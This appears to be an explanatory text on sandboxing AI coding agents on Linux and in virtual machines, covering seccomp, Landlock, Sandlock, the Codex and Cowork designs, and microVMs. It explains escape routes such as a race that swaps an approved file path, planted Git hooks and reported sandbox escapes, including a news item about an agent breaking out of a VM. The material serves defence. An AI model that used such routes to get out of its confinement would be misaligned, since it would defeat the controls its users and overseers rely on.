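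## Linux sandboxing by taking rights away from a process

A process can keep its UID and still lose rights. When Alice starts her crossword game, the program that launches it can tell the kernel to refuse certain requests from then on, including ones the kernel would normally grant to any process with UID 1000. She doesn't need a second account or an administrator for this.

*Software sandboxing* (2025), a blog post from the Lua programming project Emilua, takes its definition of sandboxing from a 2009 talk by Julien Tinnes and Chris Evans. Under this definition, a program chooses to restrict a process's privileges from its own code, without administrative authority. The post gives the example of Firefox, which can read almost everything in the user's home directory but also runs other companies' copy-protection plugins, which don't need those files. Firefox's developers can't rely on the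 traditional tools for running a program as another user, because those tools are meant for administrators.

A launcher normally sets the restrictions between fork and exec. At that point the new child process is still running the launcher's code, so it can restrict itself before exec replaces that code with the game's. The game doesn't have to be written to support the restrictions.

### Seccomp filters

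A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs each time a process makes a system call, before carrying out the call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, and its return value determines whether the kernel carries out the call, returns an error, kills the process or refers the decision to another process.

On most PCs, for example, system call 41 creates a socket, which a program needs to use the network. The call's first argument is 1 for local connections and 2 or 10 for the two versions of the internet protocol. A filter of a few lines can refuse the call when that argument is 2 or 10. The game can still exchange messages with local programs but can't open an ordinary internet connection.

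A process can't remove its own filter. The kernel keeps the filter outside the memory that the process can write to, and no system call deletes one. The process can only add more filters, and the kernel then runs them all and applies the strictest result. Child processes inherit the filters, and exec leaves them in place, so they also apply to any script that the game downloads and runs. The trusted launcher sets the filters before the untrusted game runs, so they would be useless if the game could remove them.

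A filter also reduces the danger from kernel bugs, which bubblewrap alone does little about. If the filter refuses a call, the kernel never runs its code for that call, so the game can't exploit a bug there. This helps only with calls that the game can do without. The game has to open files and allocate memory, so it can still exploit any bugs in those parts of the kernel.

### The no-new-privileges flag

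Filters would be dangerous if an ordinary user could impose them on setuid programs. A hostile program could install a filter that makes the setuid system call return success without carrying it out, then start a setuid program owned by root. When that program finished the work that needs root and called setuid to switch to an ordinary account, the call would appear to succeed and the program would continue running as root.

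Linux has a flag called no-new-privileges that stops a process from gaining rights through exec. Once the flag is on, the kernel ignores the setuid bit of every program the process starts. Any process can set the flag for itself, its children inherit it, and nobody can turn it off again. An ordinary process must set the flag before the kernel will accept a seccomp filter from it. Bubblewrap uses the flag to disable sudo inside its sandboxes.

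Landlock, the third mechanism, has the same requirement. In the kernel documentation page *Landlock*, Salaün (2026) warns that a privileged process that skips the flag can turn setuid programs into confused deputies, because they would run with raised privileges under limits they don't expect. Developers can also set the flag too late. OpenAI had to change an early version of Codex's Linux sandbox to set the flag before installing its other restrictions, which the kernel might otherwise have refused.

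The flag doesn't stop a process from becoming root inside a new user namespace, because that doesn't involve starting a setuid program.

### Why seccomp can't judge file paths

Alice mostly wants to keep the game away from particular files, and seccomp is bad at this. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the memory address where the path is stored. The filter receives only that address and can't read the path stored there. It can therefore refuse all attempts to open files or allow them all, but it can't allow the word lists and refuse the tax returns.

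Seccomp can refer the call to a second process, a supervisor, which is able to read the text. But the text can change after the supervisor has read it. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, a paper about a sandbox for AI agents, point out that if the supervisor tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the memory again. A hostile program with two threads (parts that run at the same time and share memory) can use the gap:

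1. The first thread asks to open /home/alice/shop/notes.txt. The kernel pauses it and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor reads the path and approves it.
3. The second thread overwrites the path with /home/alice/.ssh/id_ed25519.
4. The kernel reads the path from memory and opens Alice's private key.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Even without the race, the text of a path isn't enough to identify the file, because notes.txt could be a symbolic link to the key.

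### Landlock

Landlock avoids both problems because the kernel checks the file it has found, after it has read the path and followed any links. There is no text left for a second thread to change. A process restricts itself in three steps:

1. It creates a ruleset, which lists the kinds of action to forbid by default, such as reading files, writing files or connecting to a network port.
2. It adds exceptions. For files, it opens a directory and states which actions the kernel should allow on everything beneath it. For the network, it names a port.
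3. It applies the ruleset to itself with the system call landlock_restrict_self.

From then on, the kernel checks the rules whenever the process opens a file. It looks for a rule on the file's directory and on each directory above it, and refuses access if none of them grants it. The process can't remove the rules, and its later children inherit them. It can add further rulesets, up to a limit of 16. An access must satisfy every ruleset as well as the ordinary permission bits, so Landlock never gives a process a right it didn't already have.

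According to Salaün's documentation, Landlock also blocks some indirect routes to a file. The kernel stops the game from moving a file into a folder where the game would have more rights to it. The game also can't use ptrace to attach to a process outside its sandbox, so it can't read passwords from Firefox's memory even where Yama is set to 0.

Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13, and its developers have extended it in numbered versions. These are the main additions:

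| Landlock version | What a process can newly give up |
|---|---|
| 1 | reading, writing, creating, deleting and executing files |
| 4 | use of TCP ports, which web traffic normally needs |
| 6 | sending signals to processes outside the sandbox, and connecting to local sockets that have no file path |
| 9 | connecting to local sockets that do have a file path |
| 10 | use of UDP ports, which address lookups and some web traffic need |
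| 12 | use of capabilities and of new namespaces |

Landlock version 9 matters to Alice because her SSH agent's socket has a file path. On an older kernel, Landlock can hide her key files from the game but can't stop the game from using the agent to log in with those keys.

Salaün advises developers to check which version of Landlock the user's kernel has and apply whatever limits it supports. This protects the most people, but the same program may run with much weaker limits on one computer than on another, and its user may not find out. A sandbox for hostile code should probably not start if the kernel can't enforce all of its limits.

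Landlock doesn't cover files that the process opened before applying the rules, and it can't yet restrict chmod, the system call that changes a file's permission bits. So even though the crossword game couldn't read Alice's tax returns, it could still make them readable by every other account on the machine. A seccomp filter could block chmod, but that would break installers and compilers that use it to mark new programs as executable.

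### One command under all the layers

Suppose Alice's coding agent wants to run a test script in /home/alice/shop. Before the script starts, the launcher turns on no-new-privileges. It then applies a Landlock ruleset that allows reading and executing under /usr, and reading and writing under the shop folder. Last, it installs the seccomp filter that refuses internet sockets. The script makes five requests, all with UID 1000:

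| Request | Seccomp | Permission bits | Landlock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read settings.json in the shop folder | allows | allow (Alice owns it) | allows | the file opens |
| Read ~/.ssh/id_ed25519 | allows | allow (Alice owns it) | refuses | Landlock decides: "Permission denied" |
| Connect to a website | refuses the socket | not reached | not reached | seccomp decides: "Operation not permitted" |
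| Read Bob's notes, mode 0600 | allows | refuse | not reached | the permission bits decide: "Permission denied" |
| Run sudo | allows | allow | allows | sudo starts but can't become root, because of no-new-privileges |

Only Landlock distinguishes the first two requests. The seccomp filter receives the same system call with different addresses, and the permission check finds two files with the same owner.

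Alice might prefer to let the script download packages from npm and contact nothing else. Neither the filter nor Landlock can enforce this alone. A program passes the destination of a connection through memory, as it does a file path, so the filter can't read it. Landlock could allow port 443, but almost every website uses that port, including one that an attacker has set up to receive stolen keys.

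### Rules written by an administrator

SELinux and AppArmor are forms of mandatory access control, so an administrator sets their rules, though in practice the makers of the Linux distribution write most of them. AppArmor usually attaches a profile to a program's path, and the profile lists what that program may use. SELinux gives each process and file a label, and its policy states what processes with one label may do to files with another. The kernel usually assigns the profile or label when a program starts, and it checks the rules at each access.

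Such rules apply whether or not the program's developer thought about security, and users don't have to remember to turn them on. They suit a mail server, which does much the same thing every day, but they suit a coding agent badly. Alice's agent may write a new script and run it a second later, before any administrator could write a profile for it. The administrator could write one profile for the agent and everything it starts, but the folder they should be allowed to use differs from task to task. A launcher that uses Landlock can choose the folder for each task.

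Codex version 0.115.0 came with its own copy of bubblewrap, which failed on some Ubuntu machines even though the installed program at /usr/bin/bwrap worked. OpenAI traced the failure to an AppArmor profile that lets the program at that path create user namespaces but doesn't apply to copies elsewhere on the disk. OpenAI changed Codex to use the installed program when there is one.

The two approaches can work together, because the kernel grants a request only if both allow it. On Alice's laptop, AppArmor can limit which programs create user namespaces while Landlock limits which files a single test run can open.

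### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock to run the many short commands that an AI agent issues on a developer's machine. It needs neither root nor container images. Before a command starts, Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to give the kernel the fixed rules, such as which folders the command may read. When a decision depends on what the command does, a seccomp filter pauses the command and passes the system call to a supervisor outside the sandbox.

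This can limit a command to reaching npm and nothing else. Before the command starts, Sandlock looks up the permitted site's address and keeps it for the whole run. When the command tries to connect, the supervisor copies the destination from the command's memory and checks the copy against the list of permitted addresses. If the destination is allowed, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using the command's socket and its own copy of the address. The kernel doesn't reread the address from the command's memory, so a second thread can't redirect the connection by changing it there.

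Sandlock doesn't let the supervisor judge file paths at all. It leaves them to Landlock.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through a task. For example, installing packages needs the network, but running the tests afterwards often doesn't, so the supervisor can detect when the test program starts and withdraw network access. To read the new program's arguments safely, it first freezes every process that could alter them, which requires ptrace. If Yama blocks ptrace, Sandlock will not start the program. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a program's name or arguments to stop an attack, because an attacker can rename a forbidden tool.

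Sandlock can also limit damage inside the workspace, which an agent must be able to change. It can redirect a command's writes to a separate area, and Alice can keep or discard them when the command ends. If the agent deletes half the shop's code by mistake, she can discard the deletions and keep the original files. This works only for files, so it can't recall a message that the command has already sent over the network.

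Wang and Zheng give these startup times:

| Sandbox | Startup time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | about 6 ms |
| bubblewrap or Firejail, a similar tool | about 30 ms |
| Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines | about 100 ms |
| gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one | about 200 ms |
| Docker without root | about 300 ms |

Sandlock's developers measured their own tool, and they describe only one test. They timed a command that prints a line of text, running it without a sandbox, in Sandlock, and in Docker as root, and took the median of 20 runs on a PC with Linux 6.18. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. The developers don't explain where the table's other figures come from, so the table is a rough guide and not a controlled comparison.

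Even if the figures are right, how much they matter depends on how Alice uses the sandbox. If her agent runs 30 commands a minute, each in a fresh sandbox, startup takes about 9 seconds of every minute with rootless Docker, just under 1 second with bubblewrap and about 0.2 seconds with Sandlock. She would notice the first delay but probably not the difference between the other two, since the model can take several seconds to answer. She could avoid most of Docker's startup delay by running all the commands in one container, but then one command could interfere with the next.

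Sandlock slows a running program very little. The database Redis handled about 75,200 write requests a second inside it and 75,500 outside, a difference within the noise. In Docker, Redis ran at about 76 percent of its speed without a sandbox. When Sandlock's supervisor has to approve network messages, it adds about 35 microseconds to each exchange.

The evidence that Sandlock confines programs is thinner. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file and connecting to a site not on the list, and all ten gave the right result. The checks show that the rules work for straightforward requests, but not whether Sandlock can withstand a deliberate attack.

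Sandlock runs only on Linux 6.12 or later because it relies on version 6 of Landlock. Its supervisor limits memory by adding up what a command requests. This is enough to catch a faulty test, but Wang and Zheng consider cgroups stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine.

Sandlock does not try to protect against kernel flaws. Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel works correctly, and they recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile programs from many different customers. Seccomp, Landlock, SELinux and AppArmor also depend on a correct kernel, because the kernel enforces them all. A program that takes over the kernel can ignore every rule in the table of five requests.

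### How Codex combines the layers on Linux

OpenAI's Codex uses both approaches to Linux sandboxing, hiding or write-protecting files with bubblewrap and taking away rights with seccomp. In *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Bolin (2026) describes the result as a way to run commands on the user's own machine while enforcing user-controlled limits on file and network access, and as one layer of a defence that begins with the model's training.

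The sandbox is on by default, unlike Claude Code's, and has the same default limits on files and network access as on Windows. The workspace includes temporary folders such as /tmp. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, the developers' notes on the program that sets it up, describes the setup for each command:

1. Bubblewrap mounts the whole file system read-only, then makes the workspace writable.
2. It makes certain folders inside the workspace read-only again, including .git, which holds the project's history, and .codex, which holds settings for Codex. If a protected folder doesn't exist, bubblewrap blocks its path so that the command can't create it.
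3. It puts the command in new user and process namespaces. If the command has no network permission, it also gets an empty network namespace.
4. A helper inside the sandbox turns on no-new-privileges and installs a seccomp filter for network calls.
5. The helper starts the command. Any program that the command starts, such as Git or a test runner, inherits the same limits.

The network namespace and the seccomp filter overlap, so a mistake in one doesn't necessarily open the network. The protected folders matter for the same reason as the settings files that Claude Code protects. A .git folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, even when Alice uses Git outside the sandbox. Committing, or saving a new version of the code, also writes to .git, so an agent has to leave the sandbox to commit its work, and leaving normally requires approval.

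*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier Linux sandbox for Codex that used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network. OpenAI moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115 and now keeps Landlock only as a fallback that users can turn on. The need to keep protected folders read-only probably explains much of the change. Within one Landlock ruleset, a rule on any directory above a file is enough to grant access to it, so a process that may write to the shop folder may also write to shop/.git. Bubblewrap can mount a read-only folder inside a writable one, and according to OpenAI's notes, Codex keeps using bubblewrap for nested rules like this.

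Alice can let commands use the network through a proxy that checks each destination. The small helper programs that carry traffic to the proxy run inside the sandbox under her UID, so by the traditional Unix rule, a sandboxed command could have read or changed their memory. In April 2026, OpenAI changed the helpers to block such access, much as an SSH agent does, and extended the seccomp filter to block two system calls that read and write another process's memory.

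By default, a command in Codex's sandbox can read Alice's SSH keys, as in Claude Code's, and only the network limits keep it from sending them away. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, users can make files unreadable by path or by pattern, such as `**/*.env`, which covers the files where many projects keep passwords. Users should set such rules for their credentials before turning on network access.

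If the kernel won't let bubblewrap create a user namespace, Codex shows a warning at startup. Where AppArmor is the cause, the same page gives a command that turns off the restriction on user namespaces for the whole machine. That is a much broader change than adding the AppArmor profile for bwrap that Anthropic recommends to Claude Code users, so the profile is the better choice for anyone who can add one.

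When Codex runs inside a Docker container, the container may block system calls that Codex's sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises configuring the container to provide the isolation and turning off Codex's sandbox. The guide warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted code.

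*Codex Sandbox Escapes Show Why Agent Guardrails Can't Live Inside the Agent* (Smith, 2026) reports that a security researcher found flaws in the Codex sandbox in August 2026 and that OpenAI fixed them within eight days.

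## Virtual machines

With separate accounts, namespaces, seccomp and Landlock, Alice's own programs still share a kernel with the ones she distrusts, so all four protections fail if a program takes over that kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer (the guest) running on a real one (the host), and it gives the distrusted program its own kernel.

### A second kernel

A hypervisor divides the real machine's processor and memory between the host and its guests. Modern processors can run a guest's kernel at close to full speed while confining it to the memory the hypervisor has assigned. On Linux, the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the kernel. KVM works with an ordinary process, the virtual machine monitor, which simulates the guest's disk, network card and other devices.

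Suppose Alice's coding agent runs in a virtual machine and uses cat to print a settings file stored on the guest's disk:

1. The cat program makes a system call to open the file. The guest's kernel makes the usual permission check, using the guest's own users and files.
2. To get the contents, the guest's kernel writes a request for certain disk blocks into memory that it shares with the monitor, then signals the virtual disk.
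3. The signal returns control to KVM, which notifies the monitor.
4. The monitor reads the blocks from the host file that stores the guest's disk, and puts them in the shared memory.

If cat tries to open ~/.ssh/id_ed25519, the guest's kernel looks in the guest's home directory, which has no keys unless Alice put them there. The host's kernel never receives the path. A request to the virtual disk contains only block numbers, so it can't name a file in her home directory on the host. The exception is any folder she shares with the guest.

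Suppose a malicious package exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel and becomes root there. It can read everything in the guest and turn off any rule that the guest's kernel enforces, but it can still communicate only with the virtual devices. To reach Alice's other files, it normally needs a second flaw, in the monitor or in KVM. On a laptop, the monitor often runs under Alice's UID, so an attacker who takes it over gets all her rights without root on the host.

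### How much host code a program can reach

In an ordinary container, a program makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel. Filters can block some of the calls, but the program can still attack the kernel code that handles the rest. The developers of gVisor, a sandbox from Google, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise".

Their alternative is the Sentry, a second kernel written as an ordinary program. It carries out most of the functions of Linux. According to gVisor's documentation, it never passes a program's system call through to the host, though it makes its own calls when it needs something from the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that each container gets its own Sentry and a separate process to handle files, and that most of the code is in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel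 exploits. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers to run the code that Claude writes on claude.ai.

System calls take longer under gVisor, and some programs don't run because its Sentry doesn't implement every call. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below a virtual machine's because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system.

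A full virtual machine replaces the large set of system calls with a smaller set of requests to devices, but simulating a complete PC takes a lot of code. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon reduced that code. Amazon wanted to run programs from many customers on the same hardware without the weaker security of containers or the overhead of ordinary virtual machines. It built Firecracker, a monitor for microVMs, which are virtual machines stripped down to start quickly and offer little to attack. By 2020, Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services used it for trillions of requests a month.

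*Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (Jain, 2020) reports that Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code and added less than 5 megabytes of memory per microVM. According to the slides for *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (Agache and colleagues, 2020), Firecracker had 96 percent less code than QEMU, a widely used monitor for full virtual machines, which implies that QEMU had more than a million lines. Firecracker left out the BIOS, the software that starts a PC, and PCI, the standard way of connecting devices inside one. A launcher called the jailer isolates the Firecracker process, and a seccomp filter limits the system calls that process can make before any guest code runs, so an attacker who escapes from the guest is still confined by a sandbox.

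In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured five products for running code written by AI, all on one server with default settings. They counted the different host system calls that each sandbox made while running a short Python job, and looked up how many its filter would allow. The table shows three of these products and, for comparison, QEMU, which they didn't test.

| Sandbox | What handles the program's system calls | Different host calls seen | Host calls allowed |
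|---|---|---|---|
| Container, as the product Daytona runs it | the host's kernel | 62 | no filter |
| gVisor | the Sentry | 41 | 84 |
| Full virtual machine with QEMU | the guest's kernel | not tested | not tested |
| Firecracker, as the product E2B runs it | the guest's kernel | 13 | 55 |

The container row is worse than it has to be because Daytona runs its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default system-call filter. Even when enabled, that filter blocks only about 44 of more than 300 system calls.

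The amount of reachable code doesn't reveal how many bugs are in it, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted published flaws over the two years to May 2026. They found about 3,500 in the Linux kernel and 11 in the five sandbox engines together. The ratio exaggerates the difference, since many kernel flaws are in drivers and features that a sandboxed program can't use. What the 11 flaws allowed is more informative:

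| Engine | Published flaws | Flaws that could lead to an escape |
|---|---|---|
| runc, which starts most containers | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor, another microVM monitor | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun, another microVM monitor | 0 | 0 |

The flaw counts are too small to rank gVisor against the microVMs. Firecracker's two flaws both date from 2026. One was in support for PCI, which Firecracker had originally left out. The other was in the jailer, which could follow a symbolic link and overwrite a file on the host, much as bubblewrap could during setup. No one has published a complete attack that uses either flaw to take over the host. Libkrun's count is zero probably because few people have looked for flaws. Its developers don't fuzz it, which would mean testing it automatically with malformed input.

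A badly configured product can also undo much of the protection a good engine provides. Arrakis, which uses Cloud Hypervisor, let ordinary guest programs open the device that controls KVM, which gave them a large extra interface to attack. It also shipped with a version of Cloud Hypervisor last updated more than 470 days earlier. The engines' developers usually release a fix on the day they announce a flaw, but the fix protects users only once the product adopts it.

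Andronchik and Lokhmakov also ran 28 checks for information about the host. The container revealed ten items, including the disks' serial numbers, which would let a program recognize the machine later. gVisor revealed two, Arrakis one and the other two microVM products none. The checks didn't cover side channels, in which a program infers what others are doing from timing or shared hardware. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* studies one such channel, the host's cache of recently used files. gVisor handles the system calls but doesn't always make a private copy of a file, so separate sandboxes can share the cached copy.

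A Fedora Magazine guide to running Claude Code in a libkrun microVM warns that the microVM's isolation isn't completely secure and recommends a full or cloud virtual machine for dangerous software. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that an AI agent had escaped a virtual machine through a previously unknown Linux flaw.

### Qubes OS

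Qubes OS, a free desktop system first released in 2012, applies this kind of separation to everything its user does. Ordinary programs run in virtual machines called qubes, on the Xen hypervisor. Alice might have one qube for work, one for banking and one for games. Windows from all the qubes share a single screen, and the color of each window's border shows which qube it belongs to.

The network card has its own qube because its driver handles data from strangers. The part of the system that manages the qubes has no network connection. To move a file from one qube to another, Alice gives an explicit copy command and chooses the destination. She can open a suspicious attachment in a disposable qube, which the system deletes when she closes it.

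Qubes OS has long let programs in its standard qubes become root without a password. Its developers reason, along the lines of the xkcd comic, that malware in the banking qube can already reach the banking files as an ordinary user, and that root in that qube gives it no direct way into another one.

The crossword game can't read Alice's tax returns if the two are in different qubes. But programs in the same qube usually run under the same UID, so they can access each other's files as they could on any Linux machine. The protection therefore depends on how well she divides her work among qubes. Her editor, compiler and coding agent all need the web shop's code, so they probably end up in the same one. Running several guests also takes much more memory than running one desktop.

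### Claude Cowork

Anthropic first built Cowork, its agent for office work, to run entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, using the hypervisors that come with macOS and Windows. The guest had its own Linux kernel, files and list of processes. The host shared only the workspace folder the user had selected and the .claude folder, which holds Claude's settings.

The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's encrypted store for passwords and keys. The guest got a token that was valid for one session, had limited rights and could be revoked without affecting the user's own login. An attacker who took over the agent could damage the workspace but had no master credential to steal.

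Users can share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The third option prevents an agent from deleting Alice's reports by mistake, but not from overwriting them with nonsense. Anthropic warns developers of similar products to resolve symbolic links before checking whether a path is allowed, because a link inside the shared folder could lead to a file outside it.

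In this first design, the guest also ran the agent loop, the part of the harness that exchanges text with the model and acts on its tool calls. Unlike Claude Code, Cowork therefore had no process outside the sandbox that could run a command without protection.

But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the guest. Claude can now answer the user and help find the fault while the virtual machine is down. It can still use its file and web tools, but shell commands return an error.

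Anthropic also moved the local connectors out of the guest. They were hard to audit there and broke when the guest changed, and some needed to reach a database or another process on the host anyway. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user decides to install.

The virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs, so Anthropic judges that moving the loop had little effect on security. However, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* states that in local sessions, Claude's file tools, web requests and local connectors run on the host, where the application's own permission system controls them. A mistake in that system could expose Alice's files even if the virtual machine works perfectly. Cowork's file tools are therefore in much the same position as Claude Code's.

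The virtual machine caused a different problem for companies. Many install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. This software could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it, because the boundary that confined Claude also blocked the monitoring. Anthropic lets administrators export a log of events, but concedes that reading it afterwards isn't the same as watching live. A company that runs Cowork this way has to choose between an agent that can do less damage and one that its security team can observe.

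Most users no longer face this choice on their own machines. Anthropic brought Cowork to the web and mobile phones on July 7, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026). Sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, each in a temporary sandbox that the system destroys when the session ends. Some existing desktop users can still run Cowork locally, but people with the newest version of Claude can't choose to, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

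A cloud session reaches files on Alice's computer through the desktop app, and only in folders she has connected. Its commands run on Anthropic's servers rather than on the laptop that holds her SSH keys, but any file it opens is sent to those servers. Her employer's endpoint software can't monitor the session there.

### The dispute over what an agent needs

The container company Docker argues in *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) that sandboxes built from operating system features are poorly suited to coding agents, because they cover only the agent's process and not the environment it needs. The agent then has to keep asking for access to the host to install packages or run code. These sandboxes also differ from one operating system to another.

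The first objection is partly wrong, since the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex also cover every program that a command starts. But they don't provide a machine the agent can change freely. An agent can't install a system package under bubblewrap's read-only view of the system, and Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox removed most of the constant requests its own staff had faced, so Docker's complaint about them applies mainly to tasks that still don't fit in the sandbox.

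Docker Sandboxes first ran agents in containers inside one virtual machine. In January 2026, Docker released a version for macOS and Windows that isolates agents in microVMs (Docker, 2026). Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains the choice by describing the drawbacks of the alternatives. General-purpose virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory. Containers are fast, but a coding agent often needs to build and run containers itself, and doing that inside a container requires privileges that weaken the isolation. Runtimes that confine a program within a language such as JavaScript can't install system packages or run arbitrary shell commands.

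Each agent in Docker Sandboxes gets its own kernel and its own copy of Docker's background service. Docker wrote a new virtual machine monitor because Firecracker runs only on Linux, while developers also use macOS and Windows. If the agent ruins its environment, Alice can delete the sandbox and start again, though changes to her project folder remain.

OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox because Codex needs the user's own files and tools. Wiesen thought that using it would mean setting up a separate, disposable desktop and finding a way to connect it to the host.

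Docker sells businesses a version of its sandboxes with central control over policies, so it benefits if they decide that agents' built-in protection is insufficient. OpenAI sells Codex and may lose users with every extra installation step. Anthropic sells agents of both designs. Docker's claim that microVMs involve "no tradeoff" is the least convincing part of the debate, because its article gives no startup measurements and does not discuss the work of setting up the guest.

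*Sandboxing coding agents* (Lee, 2026) shows what that work involves. Lee uses Docker Sandboxes and has no stake in the product's success. For each project, Lee creates a GitHub token limited to that project, makes a separate copy of the code for each agent, stores the token in each sandbox, updates the agent and configures Git. Lee also wrote a script that lets the sandboxes sign code with a special key without access to the usual SSH keys. With this setup, Claude changed a file, signed the change and proposed it on GitHub in 30 seconds without asking for permission.

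The dispute is partly about access to files and tools. OpenAI's objection is weak for files, because sharing a folder gives a microVM the user's real files, and stronger for tools. Alice loses little if her project builds with the same Linux packages in the guest as on her laptop. But a Linux guest can't run Mac or Windows applications, so if she writes those, a sandbox on the host is the practical choice.

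### The SideKernel survey and comparison

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) asked developers whether they isolate their agents and what obstacles they face. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of these users, 26 (38 percent) currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never used one.

The 33 current and former users could name several difficulties:

| Difficulty | People |
|---|---|
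| Setting up tools, settings and logins from scratch | 8 |
| Getting ports and networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |

In this group, slowness ranked below several kinds of setup work as a difficulty, although Docker argues that developers skip a slow sandbox. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it, which was the most common reason. A faster or more convenient product won't help those people unless they also learn why they might want one.

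This was an informal online survey, and Prasakis treats its results as signals, not as estimates for developers in general. He recruited people through his own contacts, a startup community in Zurich and groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security, so he suspects that sandbox use is lower elsewhere. But some respondents probably had more protection than their answers suggest. Seven of those who said they had never used a sandbox explained that the one built into their agent was sufficient, and Codex turns its sandbox on by default.

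Prasakis used the results to build SideKernel, a microVM sandbox that runs Claude Code on a Mac. It automatically shares the current folder with the guest and makes network ports opened in the guest available on the host. The port access is convenient for testing a website, but it also lets a hostile agent offer a malicious service on Alice's machine. A small program outside the guest adds Claude's login credentials to each request, so the credentials stay out of the guest.

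He then compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes for Macs, using 23 tests based on the three main groups of difficulties:

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The tie at the top is weak evidence that SideKernel is as good as Docker's product, because Prasakis built one of the tools, chose the tests and ran them. He set the pass criteria in advance and acknowledges the bias. The tests also check only whether a feature exists, so pasting an image into Claude counts as much as blocking the network. None of them measures how well a sandbox resists attack, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

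Individual results are more useful than the totals. Only Docker Sandboxes could list the sites an agent had contacted. SideKernel could block all network access except to Claude's own service, but unlike its competitors, it couldn't allow other sites individually. All five failed to notify programs in the guest when someone edited a shared file on the host. If Alice runs her web shop's test server in the guest and edits the code on her laptop, a server that relies on these notifications won't reload the page.

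## What still crosses the boundary: files, network access and credentials

However strong the boundary is, Alice has to let some files, network traffic and credentials through it for a coding agent to be useful. A virtual machine with no shared folder, network connection or passwords would protect her laptop very well, but an agent inside it couldn't read the web shop's code, download the packages that the code depends on, or hand back its repairs.

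An attacker who uses one of these openings doesn't need a flaw in the kernel or the hypervisor. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a filter it wrote itself.

### Files that trusted programs run later

The agent changes files that Alice needs outside the sandbox, where her editor, Git and the shop's own programs open them as UID 1000. Some of those programs follow instructions in certain files. A command confined to the shop folder can't edit her ~/.bashrc, but if it can write a Git hook in that folder, Git runs the hook with all of her rights the next time she commits.

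Claude Code and Codex both make such files read-only, but Codex protects the whole .git folder, so sandboxed commands can't commit. Claude Code protects only the hooks and the configuration file in .git, which can make Git run other programs, and still allows commits. Codex's rule is less convenient but safer, because its developers don't have to identify every dangerous file in the folder.

Such a list is hard to complete. Git treats a folder as a repository if it contains a file called HEAD and folders called objects and refs, and then reads settings from that folder too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Linux sandbox therefore deletes any of these that appear at the top of the working folder while a command is running. Git also allows .git to be a file that points to a folder elsewhere, so OpenAI says Codex protects that folder as well.

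Files that don't exist yet are also hard to protect. To stop a command from creating a settings file, Claude Code on Linux puts an empty read-only file in its place and removes it afterwards. If something kills the session first, the empty file stays and Claude Code can't save its own settings there. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that can enclose a whole program, has a more serious gap on Linux. It lists the files to protect once, at launch, and Anthropic warns that the list doesn't cover anything created later in the session. If Alice's agent downloads a second project into the shop folder, it can write hooks in that project, and Git will run them if Alice commits there. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, so it protects the second project too.

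Users can add their own protections. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example for Codex that makes the workspace writable, keeps the .devcontainer folder (which holds settings for building a development container) read-only, and blocks access to password files such as .env.

#### Trusting a folder

Settings can also come with a project. Teams share them for purposes such as giving everybody's agent the same test commands, but a stranger's repository can contain them too. Claude Code and many editors therefore ask whether the user trusts a folder before acting on its settings. Claude Code once read the settings before asking, and Anthropic now advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

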